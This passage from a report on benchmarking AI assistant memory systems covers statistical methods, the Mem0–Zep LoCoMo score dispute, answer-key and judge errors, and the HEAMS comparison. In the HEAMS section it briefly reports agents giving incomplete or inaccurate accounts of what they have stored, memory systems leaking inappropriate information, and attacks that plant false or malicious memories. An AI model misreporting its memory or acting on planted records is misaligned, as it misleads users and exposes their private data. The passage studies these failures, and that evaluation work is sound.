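Errors can also arise before anyone judges the answer. In Saleh and colleagues' study, the mismatched answer format that hid leaked secrets from the scoring program also reversed a result. When the format matched, saving a revealed secret made Qwen more likely to reveal it again in a new session. With the mismatched format, saving the secret appeared to reduce leaks from 72 to 55 of 76 cases, although all 76 replies contained it whether or not it had been saved. Testers can detect this error only if they keep the raw replies. Searching them for the exact secret helps but misses paraphrases.

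### How certain are the differences?

Questions about the same conversation are not independent. If the memory system fails to store the move to Portland, it will probably get the questions about the address, the commute and the gym all wrong. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent questions is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same conversation. Suppose the 200 questions in the opening example came from 40 conversations, and ρ was 0.3. They would provide only as much information as about 91 independent questions, and the margin of error on the 24% would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 9.

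Xie and colleagues account for this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw 50 conversations at random from their 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate every score using all the questions from each drawn conversation and its control version. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. To compare two systems, they use the same draws for both. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem's combined score was 2.5 points above that of the model reading the full history, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 7.6, so they treat the two as tied. LangMem's 14.5-point lead over SimpleMem was much clearer, with an interval from 9.5 to 19.8.

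Bootstrapping fails when a system gets everything right or everything wrong, because every resample gives the same result. Wang and colleagues report an over-invalidation rate of zero with an interval from zero to zero. An exact method for 100 independent cases with no errors gives an upper limit of about 3.6%. (Even that limit says little here, since their benchmark gave PACMI no chance to make this error by following a link.)

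When two systems answer the same questions, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their averages. McNemar's test uses only the questions where one system was right and the other wrong. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from following links, the full system alone was right on 11 questions, and the reduced version alone was right on 3. If the two were equally good, each of these 14 questions would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is:

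p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

The numbers in brackets count the ways for one system to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 14 questions, and the 2 at the front is there because either system could be the one with so few wins. As Wang and colleagues point out, a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, which may not hold because each of their cases has three questions.

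None of these methods covers variation between runs, which was large in one of MERIT's tests, unless the tester repeats the experiment.

### Who decides what should follow from a change?

All these scores require the tester to know the correct revision. The user's stated rules determine it in *MEME*, but *STALE* relies on general knowledge, so people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this difficulty affects the whole field. Editing a model's knowledge is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have never agreed on a complete account of how beliefs should be revised. The paper lists twelve open problems, which concern how to define the task, how to build benchmarks, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

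Several of these problems also apply to assistant memory. Two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same message because they hold different background beliefs. A request to change a fact often doesn't include the reason for the change. If the edit is false, it is consistent with many imaginary worlds. For example, if the Louvre is in Rome, someone may have moved the building, or the French kings may have built it there, and each possibility has different consequences for Paris. Many consequences are also only probable, which makes them hard to label as right or wrong.

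The researchers responded by building a setting in which the right answer is known. They generated training text from Wikidata, trained a language model on it, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe given the same data. A Bayesian reasoner assigns each statement a probability and updates it by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. For example, if graduates of one college usually become lawyers in the training text and graduates of another usually become doctors, an edit that changes where someone studied also changes the probability the reasoner gives to each profession. The researchers then compared the edited model's probabilities with the reasoner's and found that the model fell short of that standard.

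This makes it possible to score uncertain consequences without labeling each one "true" or "false". It works because the researchers controlled the data. Nobody has comparable statistics for a real user's life, and the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. One example is the user in *STALE* who lived in Portland and later found a bark scorpion in their boot. The probabilities below are invented.

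| Explanation | Probability before the message | Chance of such a message | Probability after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has moved to the desert | 10% | 10% | 71% |
| The user is traveling or visiting | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| The user is at home in Portland | 70% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of all three products. On these assumptions, the user has probably moved. But if the initial probability of a move were 2% and that of being at home 78%, the final probability of a move would be only 33%, and a trip would be the more likely explanation. Under both sets of assumptions, the user is almost certainly not in Portland at the moment. A fair test could therefore require the assistant not to suggest a Portland restaurant for tonight, but requiring it to stop treating Portland as the user's home would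 be harder to justify.

### A minimal reporting protocol

The list below is a synthesis of the practices discussed above, not a published standard. A report on propagation should include:

1. The number of questions and conversations, the share of facts known beforehand, and all three success rates. For the opening example, with the assumed 40 conversations, this would be 60% known beforehand, 34% right afterward, 24% right both times (with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 33%) and 40% among known facts.
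2. Separate scores for facts with a new value, facts that became uncertain, facts that should not change, and questions about the past.
3. Results from an agent without memory and from a matched conversation without the change, preferably run twice. Tests of deletion also need assistants that never received the fact and assistants that kept it.
4. The judge's full instructions, including how it should mark an answer that gives both the old and new values, and its rate of agreement with people on passes and fails separately.
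5. The raw replies, with a count of those that the scoring program couldn't read.
6. Margins of error that treat each conversation as a unit, a paired test for any claim that one system beats another, and the spread over repeated runs.
7. The basis for each expected answer (a rule the user stated, general knowledge or a judgment of probability), and how often independent annotators agreed on it before they saw any system's answers. The key should also specify when asking the user counts as correct.

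## Why do vendors and outside testers report different results?

Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory systems, both report scores above 90% on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Outside researchers have measured Mem0 at 59% to 81% on LoCoMo, and below 8% on questions about facts that depend on another fact that has changed. Most of these figures are compatible because the testers used different models, settings and scoring rules, and the two companies' benchmark pages don't cover dependent facts.

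### The LoCoMo dispute

The dispute began with *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the vendor itself. It tested Mem0, Zep and several other systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, ten times each, with an LLM judge marking the answers. In the results reprinted by Bao and colleagues, Mem0 scored 66.9%, a version that stores facts as a graph scored 68.4%, Zep scored 66.0% and OpenAI's memory scored 52.9%. The 26% improvement over OpenAI that *Mem0* headlines is relative, equal to 14 percentage points. Giving the model the whole conversation scored 72.9%, higher than any of these memory systems, so the case for Mem0 rested largely on speed and cost.

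Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* objected that Mem0 had set up Zep incorrectly. Mem0 had given both speakers the role of user, although Zep expects one user and one assistant. It had also put dates in the message text instead of Zep's date field, and had run searches one after another instead of in parallel. Running searches one at a time would affect only speed, but the other two mistakes could plausibly lower accuracy. In its own run, Zep scored 75.14%, 6.7 points (about 10% in relative terms) above Mem0's graph version. The post doesn't show how much each mistake lowered Zep's score in Mem0's test.

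That 75.14% was itself a correction. A note on the post acknowledges that Zep had miscalculated an earlier score but doesn't give it. According to Atlan, a data-management company, Zep first claimed 84%, and Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, arguing that Zep had wrongly included the adversarial questions that both companies had agreed to leave out. A counting error is plausible because the two figures differ by about 394 correct answers out of 1,540, and LoCoMo has 446 adversarial questions. Counting correct answers to those questions, but leaving the questions out of the total, could produce the whole difference. After Zep's correction, the companies' figures for Zep still differed by almost 17 points.

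Both companies have since published much higher scores:

| Where the LoCoMo score appears | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's 2025 paper | 66.9% (68.4% with a graph) | 66.0% |
| Zep's first claim | | 84% |
| Mem0's reply | | 58.4% |
| Zep's corrected post | | 75.1% |
| Mem0's 2026 results | 92.5% | |
| Zep's current sales page | 91.6% | 94.7% |

Every figure in this table comes from a company with a product to sell. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* states that the two systems ran with the same prompts and judge. But its token count for Mem0 exactly matches the figure Mem0 published, so Zep may have copied some of the results instead of measuring them.

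The LongMemEval scores are no more consistent. Mem0 reports its own score as 94.4% in its *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* and 93.4% in its comparison with Zep, while Zep reports 90.4% for Mem0. Zep's score is 71.2% on Mem0's pages and 90.2% on Zep's. Mem0 warns that the scores on its leaderboard come from different setups and are not a settled ranking.

### How much do the settings matter?

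Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* lists eleven choices that can change a score, including the answering model, the prompt, the number of records retrieved and the judge. It doesn't measure their effects, but other researchers have measured them. The table combines results from Bao and colleagues, *HEAMS*, and *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), in which Singh tested his own system, Nous.

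| What differs | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model: GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 mini | Plain search on LoCoMo | 89.1% or 93.7% |
| Prompt: standard, or asking for the shortest possible answer | Plain search on LoCoMo | 89.1% or 85.8% |
| Passages retrieved: 15, 1 or 120 | Plain search on MemoryAgentBench | 48.3%, 36.6% or 33.8% |
| What counts: a correct answer, or finding the evidence | Mem0 on LongMemEval | 71.0% or 99.0% |
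| Scoring rule: LLM judge or word overlap | Nous on LoCoMo | 60.0% or 32.5% |

These effects add up when one group configures another's system. The developers of Nemori and EverMemOS, two rival memory systems, each tested Zep on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Zep scored 58.5% in the Nemori test and 81.1% in the EverMemOS test. Plain search varied even more, scoring 30.2% in the Nemori paper, 61.0% in Mem0's paper, where the model saw only two passages, and 89.1% when Bao and colleagues set it up carefully. A developer can therefore make a new system look good, even unintentionally, by comparing it with a poorly configured alternative.

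Publishing the evaluation code doesn't always resolve disagreements over scores. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page from another rival project, cites a user who ran Mem0's public code and got about 20%. A result that low probably reflects a fault in the setup, but it shows how hard these scores can be to reproduce.

Even the names of question categories can differ between papers. Bao and colleagues noticed that the four category scores in Mem0's 2025 paper don't produce its overall score. Weighted by the number of questions in each category, they average 62.1% instead of 66.9%. The paper appears to have mixed up its labels. Suppose its "open-domain" questions are the 841 that other papers call single-hop, its "single-hop" questions are the 282 that others call multi-hop, and its "multi-hop" questions are the 96 that others call open-domain. The average is then:

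(841 × 72.93 + 282 × 67.13 + 96 × 51.15 + 321 × 55.51) / 1,540 = 66.88

The same change also reproduces the paper's overall scores for Zep and for Mem0's graph version. So the overall scores are consistent, but comparisons between Mem0 and another system on "single-hop" questions probably use different questions for each system.

### Finding the evidence and answering correctly

A vendor can report how often a system finds the right record or how often it answers correctly, and these rates can differ widely. *HEAMS* measured both, counting retrieval as successful if the results included some of the evidence for the answer. On LongMemEval, Mem0 retrieved some evidence for 99.0% of the questions but answered only 71.0% correctly. Such a gap is possible because many questions need several pieces of evidence and the model can misread what it receives.

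On LoCoMo, however, Mem0 found the listed evidence for 58.1% of the questions but answered 81.2% correctly. This is an exception to Mem0's statement that retrieval scores are systematically higher than answer scores. Perhaps the same information appeared elsewhere in the conversation, or the program failed to match Mem0's rewritten facts to their original messages.

### Judges and word overlap

The scoring rule can matter almost as much. Singh scored the same answers with an LLM judge and with token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The average score over four categories was 59.97% with the judge and 32.45% with token F1, a gap of 27.5 points.

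| LoCoMo category | LLM judge | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 63.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-hop | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| Temporal | 58.6% | 51.1% |
| Open-domain | 62.5% | 10.5% |

The gap was smallest for temporal questions, where the answer is often a date, and largest for open-domain questions, which people can answer correctly in many ways. An earlier version of Singh's paper mistakenly presented the judge's scores as F1, which would have made Nous look far better than systems that other researchers had scored by word overlap.

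The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Alice is born in July" when the reference answer is "Alice was born in March". The two share three of five words, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 60%, but a correct answer in a long sentence can score close to zero. The choice of scoring rule can also change which version of a system scores higher. When Bao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 mini in their short-answer test, the judge's score rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, while F1 fell from 52.6% to 49.6%.

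### The audit of LoCoMo

LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors. An audit by Penfield Labs found errors that could affect scores in 99 of the 1,540 answers (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search term used to find the picture, and memory systems never receive that term. Another answer resolves "last Saturday" to a Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

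A perfect system would therefore score about 93.6%, but Zep reported 94.7%. If Zep used the original key, it got credit for at least 17 of the 99 faulty questions, either because the judge was lenient or because the system made the same mistakes as the key.

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic but none of the details. This leniency toward vague answers helps systems that find the right conversation but lose the facts in it.

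The audit's conclusion that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted is too strong, because real systems don't give vague answers to every question. In *HEAMS*, an agent without memory scored only 0.7% on LoCoMo, also with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but with different instructions. Still, a difference of two or three points between vendors means little when 6.4% of the answer key is wrong. Singh calls the audit independent, though the post doesn't state whether Penfield Labs has its own memory product.

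### HEAMS: one setup for several systems

HEAMS avoids some of these problems by testing every memory system with the same model, prompts and judge. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, released it in November 2026 with funding from Mozilla. GPT-5.6-Luna answered the questions with its reasoning switched off, and each search returned ten records. The six systems included an agent without memory, a buffer that puts the most recent conversation into the prompt, and the researchers' own prototype, MilaMem.

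| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 1M tokens | STALE | Deleted facts | Dependent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7% | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Buffer | 93.8% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 0% | 3.7% |
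| MilaMem | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 3.0% |

Mem0's scores in HEAMS are well below the company's own 92.5% on LoCoMo, 94.4% on LongMemEval and 64.1% on BEAM. But the gap doesn't show that Mem0 exaggerated. HEAMS describes the 2025 design, in which a language model adds, updates or removes records, and Mem0 replaced that design in April 2026. For its older version, the company reports 71.4% on LoCoMo and 67.8% on LongMemEval, both lower than the scores in HEAMS. The model also handled less text in HEAMS, only about 1,200 tokens per question including the prompt and its answer, while Mem0's recent LoCoMo result relied on about 7,000 tokens of retrieved memories per question.

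The buffer's LoCoMo score is perhaps more revealing. The buffer just puts the conversation in the prompt, yet it beat every memory system in the test and even Mem0's 92.5%. This approach doesn't work for longer histories, and on BEAM the buffer did worse than every other system with memory.

### What do the deletion and edit scores mean?

HEAMS reports that at most 3.66% of "edits" (6 of 164) succeeded. The questions come from *MEME*'s Cascade task and ask about facts that depend on the one the user changed. Corrections almost never reached these dependent facts, although the systems with memory had answered 73% to 95% of the same questions correctly before the change. The result doesn't show that users can't correct a memory. As in *MEME*, the scores were too low to show whether questions further from the change were harder.

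The deletion results depend more on the test setup. Mem0 scored zero because the adapter, the software that connected it to HEAMS, didn't give the agent access to Mem0's deletion functions. A developer who uses Mem0 directly can delete a record by its identifier. HippoRAG 2 can delete a passage only when given its exact text, so an ordinary request to forget something has no effect. Letta can edit its core memory, but its agent can't delete archived passages or the conversation history.

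MilaMem did best, forgetting 47% of deleted facts. It hides a deleted memory from search but keeps it in a log, so even a successful deletion request doesn't erase the text. The researchers designed both MilaMem and the test, and they developed MilaMem using the same families of benchmarks they evaluated it on. They also ran each configuration only once and didn't check the LLM judges against people. Small differences, such as MilaMem's two-point lead over Mem0 on LongMemEval, may therefore be unreliable. Switching off reasoning could also have lowered the scores for dependent facts, since written reasoning helped some systems in *MEME*.

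### Other results from HEAMS

Vendors usually report accuracy, cost and speed, but HEAMS also covers privacy, security and the user's control over memory. On tasks that involved writing a message, HippoRAG 2 helped the agent produce a good answer 94.8% of the time but revealed something inappropriate 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for Mem0.

The researchers then added a filter to MilaMem that checks each retrieved record before the agent sees it. Leaks fell from 57.6% to 31.8% of tasks, while the share of helpful answers fell by about 5 percentage points. A similar filter for planted false or malicious memories, applied at both storage and retrieval, raised MilaMem's resistance to attacks from 40.0% to 88.6%.

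Filters can also remove too much. When users prohibited storing one kind of information, such as health details, MilaMem with a filter later recalled at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts. But the filter also blocked some permitted facts. The problem was worst for government identity details, where the filter rejected 62 of 88 facts under policies that allowed them.

Users can't fully rely on an agent's own account of its memory. When asked what they had stored about a topic, the systems scored between 65.9% and 84.0% for completeness and accuracy. An agent with no memory scored 35.2%, mostly because it correctly reported having nothing stored and didn't mention unrelated information.

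### Why did Mem0 score 8.3% and 48.3% on STALE?

Chao and colleagues measured Mem0 at 8.3% on their benchmark of outdated memories, while HEAMS measured it at 48.3%. The benchmark uses the same 400 scenarios in both cases, but several other things changed:

| | Chao and colleagues | HEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-Luna |
| Judging | The benchmark's original rules | GPT-4o-mini with new instructions |
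| Three questions about a scenario | Asked separately | Asked in one continuing conversation |
| Mem0 | 8.3% | 48.3% |
| Model reading the history directly | 8.7% | 69.8% |

The last row suggests that Mem0 itself contributed little to the improvement. The score for the model reading the history without any memory system rose by 61 points, compared with 40 points for Mem0. Mem0 was about level with this baseline in the original test, but more than 20 points behind it in HEAMS.

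Asking all three questions in one conversation may have made the test easier. If the agent has just answered whether the user still cycles to work, it has good reason to doubt a later request that assumes they do. This could help explain why the buffer rejected 67.5% of false premises, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the original test, averaged 22%. HEAMS doesn't separate this effect from the effects of the newer model and the different judge.

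The agent without memory also passed 24.3% of the practical requests, presumably by guessing, but only 0.8% of the direct questions. Guessing therefore probably accounts for part of Mem0's 62.8% on practical requests, but it is less likely to explain Mem0's average of about 41% on the other two kinds of question.

### How well does plain search do?

In October 2026, Bao and colleagues asked whether complex memory systems are better than ordinary search over the original conversation. Their baseline, RAW-RAG, splits the history into overlapping passages of 256 tokens and never summarizes, updates or deletes any of them. It finds the 128 passages closest in meaning to the question, uses a second model to compare each one with the question, and gives the best 15 to the answering model.

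This simple method came first in six of seven comparisons with existing memory systems, though sometimes by less than a point. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Answering model | Plain search | Mem0 | Best other memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1 mini | 93.7% | 64.2% | 93.1% |
| LongMemEval | GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5% | 66.4% | 87.4% |
| LongMemEval, knowledge updates only | GPT-4.1 mini | 91.0% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
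| MEME, all tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.2% | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| MEME, Cascade only | GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| MEME, Cascade only | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.7% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

For LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the researchers took many of the other systems' scores from earlier papers, often written by people with their own system to promote. The researchers ran every system themselves on MEME, so that comparison is more reliable. On MEME, plain search took about 5 minutes to store and search ten conversations, compared with 69 minutes for Mem0.

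Plain search works well elsewhere but does very badly on dependent facts, partly because it often fails to retrieve all the information needed. On MEME's Tracking and Cascade questions, it returned the values needed for the answer 90.5% of the time. But it returned everything needed to work out which value was current, such as the dependency rule and the change that triggered it, for only 56.4% of the questions (149 of 264).

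Retrieval can't be the only problem, though. Even if all 100 Tracking questions were among those 149, the search must have returned everything needed for at least 49 of the 164 Cascade questions. DeepSeek answered only 6 of them correctly. The same model scored 82% when it received only the relevant evidence, so the other passages, or the old value among them, probably misled it.

Bao and colleagues also examined how often Mem0 revises its records. On LoCoMo, updates and deletions made up 4.4% of its decisions about what to do with new information, and only 1.9% of all decisions actually changed or removed a record. When the researchers prevented Mem0 from updating or deleting anything, its score rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. None of LoCoMo's questions requires an update, so this result doesn't show that updates are useless.

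### Do vendors publish a propagation score?

Mem0 made a similar change to its product in April 2026. According to Mem0, the new version adds records without overwriting or deleting any when it processes a conversation. It scores 93.6% on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, but the company acknowledges that an old fact can now appear in the search results next to a newer one. If a user moves to Portland, this version would keep both addresses and the 35-minute commute, and the answering model would have to infer that the commute no longer applies.

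The knowledge-update score covers only the fact that changed, such as a user's address, so it doesn't measure whether the model also updates facts that depend on it, such as the user's commute. Neither Mem0's nor Zep's benchmark pages give a score for dependent facts. Zep advertises that every fact has dates for when it became valid and when it stopped being valid. These dates could help a model choose the current address, but Zep's description of the feature doesn't show whether the model would also update the commute.

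Mem0 states that no widely adopted public benchmark directly scores how systems forget, merge duplicates and reconcile contradictions. Whether this is true depends on the meaning of "widely adopted", since *MEME* and *STALE* both appeared in May 2026. Mem0 also recommends DolphinBench, a newer benchmark with 600 tasks that tests whether memory improves an agent's actions. Two of its three authors also wrote the 2025 Mem0 paper. In describing the benchmark, Mem0 mentions task completion, cost and speed, but not dependent facts.

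Some companies have helped build tests that come closer to measuring whether updates propagate: MemTensor, which makes MemOS, worked on MemOps, and Genies worked on Memora. Both benchmarks measure the use of outdated information, but neither has a separate score for facts that depend on a changed one. The assistant makers' documentation that Ding and colleagues compared explains which memories users can view, edit and delete, but doesn't report how often a change carries over to other memories.

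The available propagation scores for Mem0 therefore come from outside testers, and they agree much more closely than the LoCoMo scores do. Mem0 got 3% of the Cascade questions right in *MEME*, 2.4% in *HEAMS*, and 4.3% or 7.3% in the tests by Bao and colleagues, depending on the model. All three groups used the same conversations, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result on different data. *HEAMS* and Bao and colleagues also describe Mem0's older design, so their results don't show how well the April 2026 version would do.
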